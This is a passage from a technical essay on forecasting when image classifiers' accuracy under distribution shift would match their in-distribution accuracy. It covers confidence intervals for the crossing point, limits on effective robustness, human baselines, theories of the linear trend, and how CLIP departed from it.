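Probit and logit lines fit real data about equally well, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found for ImageNetV2, but they can give different crossings. In the invented example, when B scores 70%, the probit crossing is at 96.6%, close to the logit result. When B scores 66%, the error rate at the crossing is about one in 48,000 images on the probit line and one in 12,700 on the logit line. When B scores 64%, the logit line has no crossing, but the probit line still has one, at fewer than one error in 10³⁷ images. That crossing is too extreme to matter in practice, but it shows that the choice of transform can determine whether a crossing exists.

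### Why the uncertainty can be unlimited

The distance from the most accurate model to the crossing shows where the instability comes from. Let d be the vertical gap, in logits, between the line and the diagonal at that model. The gap shrinks by w − 1 for each unit increase in logit(x), so the line meets the diagonal after another d/(w − 1) units.

When model B scores 70%, d is 0.539 and w − 1 is 0.277, which gives a distance of 1.9. At 66%, d is a third larger, at 0.723, but w − 1 has fallen by two thirds, to 0.090, and the distance is 8.1. Most of the increase comes from the smaller denominator. When w − 1 is close to zero, a small error in the slope can change the distance greatly, and an error large enough to change the sign of w − 1 makes the crossing disappear.

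A forecast in the form "99.99%, plus or minus something" is therefore misleading. The usual shortcut for the error of a ratio assumes that small errors in the slope have small, roughly symmetric effects, which isn't true here. *Fieller's method*, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids the assumption. It tests every possible crossing and keeps those that the data do not rule out:

1. Pick a candidate value t for logit(x*).
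2. Compute the fitted gap between line and diagonal at t, which is G(t) = b + (w − 1) · t.
3. Compute the variance of this gap, Var(b) + 2t · Cov(b, w) + t² · Var(w).
4. Keep t if G(t) is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

The values that remain form a 95% confidence set. On a plot with logit axes, these are the points where the line's 95% confidence band includes the diagonal. Far to the right, the gap between the line and the diagonal and the standard error of that gap both grow in proportion to t. The gap outgrows 1.96 standard errors only if w − 1 is more than 1.96 times the standard error of w, which means the slope differs significantly from 1. Otherwise the set has no upper limit below 100%.

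For the invented example, suppose that each model's accuracy under shift comes from a separate sample of 1,000 images and that the in-distribution accuracies are exact. If B scores 70%, the slope of 1.277 has a standard error of 0.096, and the 95% interval for the crossing runs from 90.9% to 99.98%. The interval is finite but asymmetric, extending about six points below the estimate and three and a half above it. Its upper end corresponds to one error in 5,600 images, compared with one in 29 at the estimate.

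If B scores 66%, the standard error is 0.095, which is larger than w − 1. The confidence set then includes all accuracies above 97.4% and all those below 0.08%. The lower piece comes from lines with slopes below 1, which the data do not exclude. With 10,000 images per model, the interval becomes finite again, but it runs from 99.8% to an accuracy with one error in more than 100 billion images.

These intervals include only the sampling error of two accuracies. In a real fit, the models also scatter around the line, related models aren't independent data points, and the shape of the curve is uncertain, so the forecast will be less certain than these intervals suggest.

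The bootstrap that Taori and colleagues used for their confidence bands offers a more visual check. An analyst can refit the line many times, compute b/(1 − w) for each refit, and count the refits with no crossing above 50%. In the invented example with 1,000 images, random variation in the test results would leave about 0.2% of refits without such a crossing if B scores 70%, about 17% if B scores 66%, and half if B scores 64%.

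Forecasters should report the share of refits with no crossing and count those refits as lying beyond every crossing that exists. The gap never closes in these refits, so dropping them because a histogram has no place for them makes the forecast look both earlier and more certain. If they make up more than 2.5% of the refits, the upper end of the 95% interval is "never", and only the lower end is informative.

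The published intervals for the raw lines give a rough idea of how uncertain the crossing is in real data. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found 95% intervals of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope and −26.0 to −17.8 for the offset. A steeper line needs a lower offset to pass through the same points, so the highest slope goes with the lowest offset and the lowest slope with the highest offset. These pairings give crossings between about 137% and 254%. For CIFAR-10, the same method gives about 103% to 107%, a much narrower range because the slope of 1.69 is far from 1. Both ranges lie entirely above 100% accuracy, which no model can reach.

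### The upper limit on effective robustness

If the diagonal is the best that a model can reach, it also limits effective robustness. Effective robustness is ρ = y − β(x), and y cannot exceed x, so

ρ ≤ x − β(x).

The limit is simply the vertical distance from the baseline curve to the diagonal. The table gives it for the invented example in which B scores 66% and for the fitted ImageNetV2 curve, in percentage points:

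| In-distribution accuracy | Limit, invented example | Limit, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 80% | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 1.3 |

If effective robustness shrinks as models become more accurate, the reason may be how it is calculated. In the invented example, a perfectly robust model with 60% accuracy has an effective robustness of 20 points, and one with 90% accuracy has 7.6 points. A plot of effective robustness against accuracy would show a steep decline, even though neither model loses any accuracy under the shift.

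The falling limit on effective robustness does not explain every decline. Andreassen and colleagues tracked models pretrained on a large image collection as they continued training on ImageNet. The models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose and then fell to zero, even though their accuracy on both datasets kept improving. At 85% ImageNet accuracy, about the level of the best standard models in 2020, the limit is still 9.8 points. The lower limit would explain a modest decline but not a fall to zero, so these models had actually returned to the trend.

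Dividing effective robustness by its limit separates the two effects and gives the share of the gap that a model has closed. The model with 300 million additional training images had an effective robustness of 1.1 points where the curve predicted a drop of 8.6, so it had closed about an eighth of the gap. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss on ImageNetV2 at 12 points for most ImageNet models and 6 for the CLIP models. At 75% ImageNet accuracy, where the limit is 12.2 points, a model that lost 6 points would have closed about half of the gap. The share becomes useless close to a crossing because computing it again means dividing by a number near zero.

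### When the diagonal is the right target

So far, the ideal has been equal accuracy on both test sets. Fang and colleagues argue that a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should ideally also have 75% on ImageNetV2, because humans can do it.

The evidence comes from Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the researchers trained themselves on 3,000 ImageNet images and wrote a guide to the finer distinctions between classes. Then each of them labelled the same 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, in shuffled order. Many photographs show several things from the class list, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid label. They call this *multi-label accuracy*. They scored 72 models in the same way, including the three in this table:

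| Participant | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

No human lost more than 0.9 points, and one gained 0.5, while these three models lost between 5.3 and 8.5. The humans' high accuracy does not explain the difference, because Human A was less accurate than AdvProp and FixRes on ImageNet but more accurate than both on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness is based on the same comparison, so Human A would score well on it.

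A small true gap remains possible, because with 1,000 images from each source, the 95% interval for one person's gap typically extends about 2 points in either direction. Three of the five participants had helped annotate these images earlier and stayed away from the data for six months to avoid remembering the labels, but the two newcomers showed the same small gaps. Participants could take as long as they liked and consult 100 example images per class, so the result concerns careful experts and is weaker evidence about people glancing at a photo.

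The comparison does show that equal accuracy on these two sets is possible well below 100%. A crossing at 99.99% therefore predicts only where ordinary models would end up if they kept following the curve. It does not mean that robustness requires near-perfect accuracy. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, conclude that making a robust model means making one that does not lie on the line with earlier models.

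There is less human evidence for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues tested people on the images that models found hardest, and average human accuracy did not differ significantly between the old and new images. Most shifted test sets have no human comparison this careful, so for them it is an assumption that ideal robustness lies on the diagonal.

### Several right answers and wrong labels

The diagonal is less clearly right for *top-1 accuracy*, the usual measure and the one behind the published ImageNet curves, which counts only the official label as correct. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 30.0% of ImageNet images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label. Suppose a classifier always gives a valid label, and picks the official one half the time when there are several.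 It would score 85.0% on ImageNet and 82.8% on ImageNetV2, which is 2.2 points below the diagonal even though none of its answers are wrong.

For each image, Anzaku and colleagues took as many of a model's top predictions as the image had valid labels, and compared those predictions with the labels. Across 315 models, this substantially reduced the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. They conclude that much of the well-known drop is an artefact of evaluation. That seems right for part of the drop, but Shankar and colleagues also accepted every valid label, and the models they tested still lost 5 to 8 points on images that humans labelled without trouble.

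Label problems matter most near the top of the accuracy scale, where a crossing is likely to be. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes new ImageNet annotations that reflect human judgements about which labels fit each image. Several models matched these annotations better than the original ImageNet labels did. So did an ensemble of the three best models, which scored 91.2% on the new annotations and 89.0% on the original labels. A model with 99.99% accuracy on the original labels would have to reproduce their mistakes, and people would consider it a worse classifier than the ensemble. Even a correctly calculated crossing at that level would therefore not describe a desirable model.

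Correcting ImageNet's labels has also changed the human reference accuracy. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports multi-label accuracies of 97.8% for a large vision model and 97.4% for the best human from the earlier study, on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The human was still more accurate on objects, at 99.0% against 98.1%. Humans and models can therefore be compared at nearly equal in-distribution accuracy, but the test used no ImageNetV2 images, so it doesn't show whether the gap under distribution shift has also closed.

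### Shifted sets that are simply harder

A shifted set may also contain harder pictures, which would lower the accuracy of any classifier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that this happened by accident with ImageNetV2. Its makers matched the new images to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked an image as an example of its class. But with only about ten workers per image, the measured frequency was noisy. Because the pool of new Flickr photos contained many poor examples, a measured frequency of 75% was more likely to be an overestimate for a new photo than for an ImageNet photo. Matching on the measured values therefore let in images that were harder than they appeared.

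Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified calculation. If n workers judge each image, the new set behaves as if a share n/(n + α + β) of its images had the intended difficulty and the rest came from the unfiltered pool. Here α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies. With α = β = 2, as in their illustration, ten workers would leave 29% of the images at the pool's difficulty.

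They then collected 40 new judgements per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2 had been slightly higher in the original measurements. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained. A better-matched ImageNetV2 would have given a baseline curve that was much closer to the diagonal and crossed it at a different point.

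This is hard to reconcile with the human results, since trained people found the two sets about equally easy. Plausibly, the two studies measured different kinds of difficulty. A crowd worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures may skip a real but awkward example of a class, while an expert with a guide and plenty of time will recognise it. If so, the diagonal is a fair target for a capable classifier, but a model's distance from it still partly reflects the choice of pictures. If even experts did worse on a shifted set, a curve through their accuracies would be a better reference, and the point to compute would be where the models' trend crosses that curve.

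### Equal averages and other shifts

Even a model that actually reaches the diagonal can lose accuracy on some kinds of images, because the diagonal only compares averages. Suppose half of the images in each test set show indoor scenes and the rest show outdoor scenes. Under the shift, a model's accuracy might fall from 95% to 85% on the indoor images and rise from 85% to 95% on the outdoor ones. Its overall accuracy would be 90% on both sets, so it would count as ideally robust, but someone who used it indoors would see three times as many errors under the shift.

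In the human study, FixRes and Human D had nearly the same multi-label accuracy on ImageNet, 95.5% and 95.7%, but made different errors. On objects alone, the model scored 95.0% and the human 98.8%, so the human's errors were mostly on animals. Shankar and colleagues found ten images that all five humans got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got 27 images wrong, 19 of them of objects. Only two images were in both groups.

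A crossing on one shifted set is also weak evidence of a crossing on another. When Andreassen and colleagues tested a single model on three shifts at the end of its training, its effective robustness had vanished on ImageNetV2 but not on ObjectNet or ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. A forecast from one of these shifts would have been wrong for the others. Similarly, if we looked only at the version of the ImageNet replication with the most frequently selected images, on which models gained accuracy, we would conclude that ordinary models had already passed the diagonal by 2019.

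## Whether there is a reason for the trend to continue

A theory of why models line up could justify extending the baseline curve, which a tight fit alone cannot do. The theory would specify the conditions that produce the line, so we could ask whether new models will still meet them. One of the two main theories derives the line from how the data shift, and the other derives it from the similarity between models.

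### A line from Gaussian data

*Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues, contains a simple mathematical model that produces a nearly straight line on probit axes. The task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and the same variance σ² in every direction, so the classes are two round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ. The shift changes the mean and the noise:

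μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α rescales the class means and γ rescales the noise. Δ is a random direction of length 1, and β determines how far the means move along it.

The theorem is about linear classifiers, which weight the d numbers by a vector θ and predict the class from the sign of the sum. On the original data, such a classifier has the accuracy

acc = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The expression in the brackets is therefore the probit of the accuracy. Putting in the shifted mean and noise gives

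Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ/‖θ‖.

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is the classifier's deviation from that line, and it depends on how closely θ happens to align with Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. So if θ is independent of Δ, the deviation is small. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than

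(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

Any classifier trained only on the original data meets the independence condition.

Miller and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.03. For these values, the typical deviation is 0.05 on the probit scale and the 95% bound is 0.14. A classifier with 90% accuracy would score 81.5% under shift, with a typical deviation of 1.3 points. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also followed the line in the simulation, although they aren't linear and the theorem doesn't cover them.

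### Why this model predicts no crossing

The line in the theorem has no intercept, so a classifier with 50% accuracy, which is guessing when there are two classes, has a probit of zero and should also score 50% under shift. Between 50% and 100% accuracy, the line stays below the diagonal if α/γ is less than 1, above it if α/γ is greater than 1, and on it if α/γ equals 1. A weak classifier could still land on the other side of the diagonal by chance, but with the simulated values, the gap between the line and the diagonal exceeds the 95% bound once accuracy is above about 67%.

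Fitted lines do have an intercept. In the published logit fit for ImageNetV2, a model with 50% accuracy on ImageNet scores 38% under shift. The invented example with a crossing at 96.5% combined a negative intercept with a slope above 1, which the Gaussian model cannot produce. The theorem therefore does not support that forecast, however well the line fits.

For real data, Miller and colleagues offer a conjecture that includes an offset. It concerns models trained by *empirical risk minimisation*, meaning that they minimise the average error on the training set. The conjecture is that all such models trained on CIFAR-10 lie within one percentage point of a curve

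acc′ = Φ(slope · Φ⁻¹(acc) + offset)

for the shift to the 2018 replication, and likewise for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. This would permit a crossing if the fitted slope and offset imply one. It also sets no upper limit on accuracy, so it covers models that nobody has trained yet. But it restates the observed pattern as a general claim and doesn't explain it, and its proposers say that their experiments are evidence for it and not proof.

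The skill-and-difficulty model that Recht and colleagues proposed also allows an offset. Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear what "difficulty" corresponds to in real images. They add that neither that model nor their own can predict which real shifts will give a line.

Within its assumptions, the Gaussian model justifies extending the line, because the theorem holds for a classifier at 99% accuracy as well as for one at 70%. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier at 99% would score 94.8% under shift, and one at 99.9% would score 98.5%. Ordinary models would therefore continue to score lower under shift than without it until they reached 100%.

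### What breaks the Gaussian line

The assumption that the shift is independent of the classifier is easy to violate. If someone chooses Δ to hurt a particular classifier, the deviation term no longer averages out. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues pointed the shift directly against a single classifier and reduced its length from 1 to 0.03. For a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy, this would lower accuracy under shift from 81.5% to about 66%. Dependence can also help a model. In the simulation, adding training examples from a distribution related to the shifted one raised accuracy under shift but somewhat lowered in-distribution accuracy.

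The line also depends on the noise being equal in all directions. Suppose one classifier uses a feature with a signal of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, while another uses a feature with a signal of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, so both are 84% accurate. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 76% and the second's to 54%. The second falls further because its signal is only a tenth as large. The two classifiers have the same in-distribution accuracy but end up 22 points apart, so no curve based on in-distribution accuracy alone could predict both results.

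Miller and colleagues tested this on real images. Ordinary Gaussian noise, with the same variance at every pixel and no correlation between pixels, had given one of the worst fits on CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.44. They replaced it with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, which should restore the line if the theory is right, and R² rose to 0.93. This is the best evidence that the theory captures something about real shifts, although photographs do not form two round clouds, as the theory assumes, and the experiment provides no evidence about accuracies above those of the tested models.

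### How widely the line holds

The empirical case is much broader than the theory. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and evaluated them and their training checkpoints about 100,000 times. The models included nearest neighbours, logistic regression, kernel machines, random forests and many convolutional networks. These are the shifts on which they report a linear trend:

| Standard data | Shifted data | Models | R² (probit) |
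|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the 2018 replication | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, images from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, poses of rendered objects | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
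| FMoW, land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, animals in camera-trap photos | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The last value does not indicate a precise trend. Part of the scatter is measurement error, because the iWildCam score is an average over 182 classes, many with ten or fewer test photos.

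On CIFAR-10, classical methods fall on the same line as deep networks. Changing a model's size, regularisation or learning rate moves it along the line, as does stopping training early or using only a small part of the training set. An ordinary new architecture should fall on the line too, because the line has held across bigger changes of method than the step from one convolutional network to the next. The evidence is weaker for models trained on different data, because these CIFAR-10 fits used only models trained on the CIFAR-10 training set.

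*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, again found a correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift. Larger models lost less accuracy under shift, but a partial correlation controlling for in-distribution accuracy showed no separate benefit from more parameters. Making models bigger seems to improve accuracy under shift only as much as the trend predicts from their in-distribution accuracy.

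The trend also has clear exceptions, such as Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples in which models look for tumours. Its shifted test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not help, and the R² of the fit was 0.39. Training with colour changes that imitate differences between hospitals raised it to 0.77, or 0.95 when combined with averaging. All of those models had fairly high in-distribution accuracy, though, so it is unclear whether weaker ones would fit the trend.

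The way the test set was assembled may be part of the cause. Its 85,054 image patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other, so they can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent patches would. When Miller and colleagues imitated this by filling CIFAR-10 test sets with altered copies of a few images, the linear trend largely disappeared.

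An earlier version of iWildCam had a different flaw, which was that it split bursts of photos at random between the training set and the standard test set, so models were tested on near-copies of their training images. Most fine-tuned models had similarly high in-distribution scores but very different scores under shift, so the points formed a nearly vertical band. Several CIFAR-10 corruptions besides Gaussian noise also lack a good linear fit, and adversarial examples do not follow a line. On some other shifts, models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

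### The line outside its fitted range

The testbed includes a small test of extrapolation, though toward lower accuracy rather than higher. Miller and colleagues fitted the ImageNet lines to standard neural networks, then added weak classical models whose accuracy was far below the networks'. The weak models landed fairly close to the extended line on four of the seven natural shifts (ImageNetV2, one set of video frames, sketches, and artistic renditions). They missed it on ObjectNet, the YTBB video frames, and ImageNet-A, where the fit already had two pieces.

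These models differ from the networks in both method and accuracy, so either difference could be the cause. Having accuracy close to chance may also matter, and that problem has no exact counterpart at the top of the accuracy range. But nothing in the fits indicated which three shifts would go wrong.

There is only a hint that the trend changes at high accuracy. The two most accurate CIFAR-10 models in the testbed, which learned from extra unlabelled images, were above the line on one replication and below it on the other. Miller and colleagues could not tell whether the extra data caused this or whether the trend stops being straight there.

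### Models that succeed on the same images

Mania and Sra start from the models, and their main assumption is that a more accurate model rarely gets an image wrong that a less accurate one gets right. The *dominance probability* of two models is the share of images that the less accurate one gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If it is zero for every pair, the models are *ordered*, meaning that each one gets right every image that the less accurate ones do, and more.

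Suppose three ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three are right on 60% of the images, the two better models on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. If a shift lowers the share that all three get right to 50% and raises each of the 10% groups to 12%, the models score 50%, 62% and 74%. Plotted against the original accuracies, these scores lie exactly on a line. If instead the first 10% group grows to 12% and the second shrinks to 8%, the models score 50%, 62% and 70%. The line through the weakest and strongest models then predicts 60% for the middle one, which is only 2 points off.

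For the line to survive, the shift must not change the sizes of these groups too differently. Three models have eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. Leave out the images that all three get right and those that all three get wrong, because changes in these move all three points up or down together. Write P for the share of one of the other six patterns on the original data and Q for its share after the shift. Mania and Sra require

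(1 − δ₁) · P − ν₁ ≤ Q ≤ (1 + δ₂) · P + ν₂

for each of the six patterns and every set of three models. The smaller the four constants, the closer the points must lie to a line.

Both conditions are necessary for the argument. In one of their examples, ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% score 50%, 90% and 90% after a large shift, so the middle model is 20 points off the line. In another, the shift is no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, but the models make their mistakes independently. The middle model is then 16.3 points off the line, whereas ordered models could be off by at most 5.5.

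For 66 ImageNet models, Mania and Sra found that every dominance probability was below 9% and 76% of them were below 5%. If two models with 60% and 70% accuracy made mistakes independently, the probability would be 18%. The shift to ImageNetV2 satisfied the inequality with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. They excluded a 67th model because it made the two datasets look much further apart. That model was also close to the line, so the conditions are sufficient for a line but not necessary. On CIFAR-10 they needed δ₂ = 1.7, which on its own gives a poor guarantee, although most patterns changed much less than that.

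The argument explains an approximate line better than a precise one. The ImageNet models deviate from a straight probit line by at most 1 point, which is closer than the bounds require. A two-piece linear fit on raw axes is almost as good, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998. Mania and Sra say that the good probit fit might be a chance result of the models lying close to the bounds. So similarity between models gives no reason to prefer the probit curve over one that fits the same points but bends differently above them.

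### What similarity allows beyond the best model

The theorem is about interpolation, since it limits how far a model can be from the line through a weaker and a stronger one. To apply it to a future model, we have to assume that the new model also meets both conditions. Suppose the best current model scores 83% on ImageNet and 72.6% on ImageNetV2, and a new one scores 93% on ImageNet. If the models are ordered and the measured constants still hold, the new model must gain between 4.8 and 15.4 points on ImageNetV2. The logit curve predicts a gain of 14 points and the raw line predicts 11, both within this range. Reaching the diagonal would take more than 20 points, which is outside it. If the new model may fail on 5% of the images where the old one succeeds, the range widens to between about 1 and 20 points.

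Even this wide range depends on the images that all existing models get wrong, because an ordered new model gets its extra correct answers from them. The condition on the shift does not cover these images, and existing models cannot show which of them a better model would solve. The images may show rare objects or odd viewpoints, or have wrong labels, and the shifted set may contain many more of them or many fewer. Past data can suggest, but not prove, that they will behave like the last group that models learned to solve.

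Mania and Sra describe three ways in which a new model could be more robust than its predecessors:

- It is more accurate and stays on a line whose slope is greater than 1 on raw axes. Its accuracy gap shrinks, but its effective robustness is zero.
- It gets images right that are much more common in the shifted set than in the original one. The inequality held for the earlier models but fails once the new model is included. They suggest that this might happen with different training data.
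- It isn't similar to the earlier models, so it can lie above or below the line even if the shift is small.

They guessed that CLIP was an example of dissimilarity. Andreassen and colleagues later compared the ImageNet predictions of all pairs of models in their testbed and concluded that effectively robust models break the dominance assumption, not the assumption about the shift. But high dominance probabilities don't by themselves show that the assumption about the shift holds, and they don't translate directly into robustness. One version of CLIP had a slightly higher average dominance probability than a BiT-L model pretrained on a large image collection, but the CLIP version had no effective robustness, while the BiT-L model had 1 point.

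A model can easily differ from other models without being useful. Miller and colleagues mention a classifier that uses a good model on some images and guesses on the rest. On the published CIFAR-10 curve, a model with 95% accuracy scores 87.8% under shift. If it guessed on half of the images, its accuracy would fall to 52.5% without shift and 48.9% under shift. The curve predicts 40.4% under shift for an ordinary model with 52.5% accuracy, so the guessing model has an effective robustness of 8.5 points. It also badly violates dominance, because it fails at random on images that much weaker models get right.

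Whether future models will remain similar is an open question, partly because Mania and Sra don't know why current ones are. Language models seem to be getting more similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that similarity beyond what accuracy alone would produce rises strongly with capability, and that question difficulty explains little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlated errors among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. These results make it more likely that a new language model will resemble its predecessors. But the second result is based on how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models could do that every time and still fail on mostly different questions, so dominance has to be measured separately.

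### Testing the assumptions on a new generation

Most of these assumptions can be tested if developers publish which test examples each model got right. Overall accuracies aren't enough.

Researchers can test dominance before anyone has collected shifted data by pairing the new model with each older one and counting the standard test images that only the less accurate model gets right. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, a share of 5% has a standard error of only 0.1 points. This share, the dominance probability, should be compared with the shares for earlier pairs of models at similar accuracies and with the share expected from independent mistakes. When the new model is very accurate, a low share alone is little evidence of dominance. If the older model scores 90% and the new one 98%, the share cannot exceed 2%, and independent mistakes would give 1.8%.

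A forecaster can test the condition on the shift by grouping the new model with pairs of older ones and comparing how often each right-and-wrong pattern occurs on the two test sets. The most important pattern is the one where only the new model is right. If it covers 2% of ImageNet, the earlier constants allow it to cover between 0.9% and 3.6% of ImageNetV2. A share of 5% would mean that the new model has learned something that matters more under the shift, and that the old line is a poor guide to its accuracy there. This test needs predictions on the shifted set, so it can explain why a forecast failed but can't be used to check the forecast in advance.

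The Gaussian model's assumption that the classifier is independent of the shift is harder to check. One cannot tell from predictions on one shifted set whether a model resists the shift in general or was trained on data that happened to resemble that set. Testing on a second set, collected in the same way after training ended, would rule out that the model had seen the images themselves, but only the training data can show whether it had seen similar ones. If the makers of a test set chose images that one model misclassified, as with ImageNet-A, one can also check whether closely related models do unusually badly on it.

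Unequal noise, or any other property that in-distribution accuracy does not capture, would cause models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy to vary widely in accuracy under shift. Before attributing this spread to the models, an analyst should resample the test data in its natural groups, such as whole slides or whole cameras. If the spread is no larger than resampling produces, the test set is too small to show whether the models differ. If it is larger, a forecast based only on in-distribution accuracy omits something that affects accuracy under shift.

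## When the training data change

Training data are the most important factor that a forecast can miss if it uses only in-distribution accuracy. Models trained on similar data tend to fall on the same line, and changing the data often moves them to a different one. A curve fitted to one model generation can therefore mispredict every model in the next, as happened with CLIP in 2021.

### How CLIP left the ImageNet line

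Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training uses a *contrastive loss*, which makes the lists for an image and its own text more similar and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its list with the lists for short descriptions of every class, such as "a photo of a lion", and picks the class with the closest match. CLIP can classify ImageNet's test images this way without any training on ImageNet's labelled images, which makes it a *zero-shot* classifier.

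Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list the scores of CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions. It scored 63.4% on ImageNet. The table compares its accuracy under shift with what one would expect of an ImageNet-trained model at that level:

| Shifted test set | Expected | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
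| ImageNetV2 | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of ImageNet classes) | under 14% | 42% | over 28 points |
| ImageNet-A | near chance (0.5%) | 31% | about 31 points |

The expected value for ImageNetV2 comes from Andreassen and colleagues' published logit curve. For sketches, Mayilvahanan and colleagues put the ImageNet line at roughly 14% for a model with 68.3% accuracy, so the line must be lower at 63.4%. Part of the ImageNet-A difference probably arises because that test set is based on the weaknesses of ResNet-50, which a model trained so differently may not share.

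CLIP ViT-B/32 also scored 69% on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, and 44% on ObjectNet. The best available comparison for these two sets uses OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report that OpenCLIP models trained on the web collection LAION have an effective robustness of 39.8 points on ImageNet-R and 6.9 on ObjectNet. These figures would probably be higher against a baseline of ImageNet models alone, because the baseline in the study also includes web-trained models.

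The size of the jump thus depended heavily on the shift. On ImageNetV2, CLIP ViT-B/32 was 0.22 above the curve on the logit scale, so its odds of a correct answer were 1.25 times the expected odds. On sketches, it was more than 1.5 above the curve, and its odds were at least 4.5 times the expected odds. Someone who followed only ImageNetV2 would have noticed a modest improvement and missed how badly the old trend underpredicted accuracy on sketches.

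The jump also did not extend to every kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did not improve on comparable standard models on shifts other than the natural ones.

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. They warned that the result did not establish the cause, because CLIP differed from earlier models in its data, its use of text and its lack of training on ImageNet. Most of the advantage disappeared when they adapted CLIP to ImageNet.

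### Separating the images from the text

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of text in training, the wording of the class descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss.

To isolate the effect of text, they needed images with both captions and class labels. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text contained the class name for 94% of the images. They then used these images to train two models with the same image network, a CLIP model that learned from the captions and an ordinary classifier that learned from the class labels.

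Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend lines, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The best CLIP model trained on the plain captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2. For that ImageNet score, the published logit curve predicts 23.0% on ImageNetV2. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The converse experiment kept the web images and removed most of the text. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They started from a network trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture. They then labeled 1.7 million images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and trained an ordinary classifier on those images.

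| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

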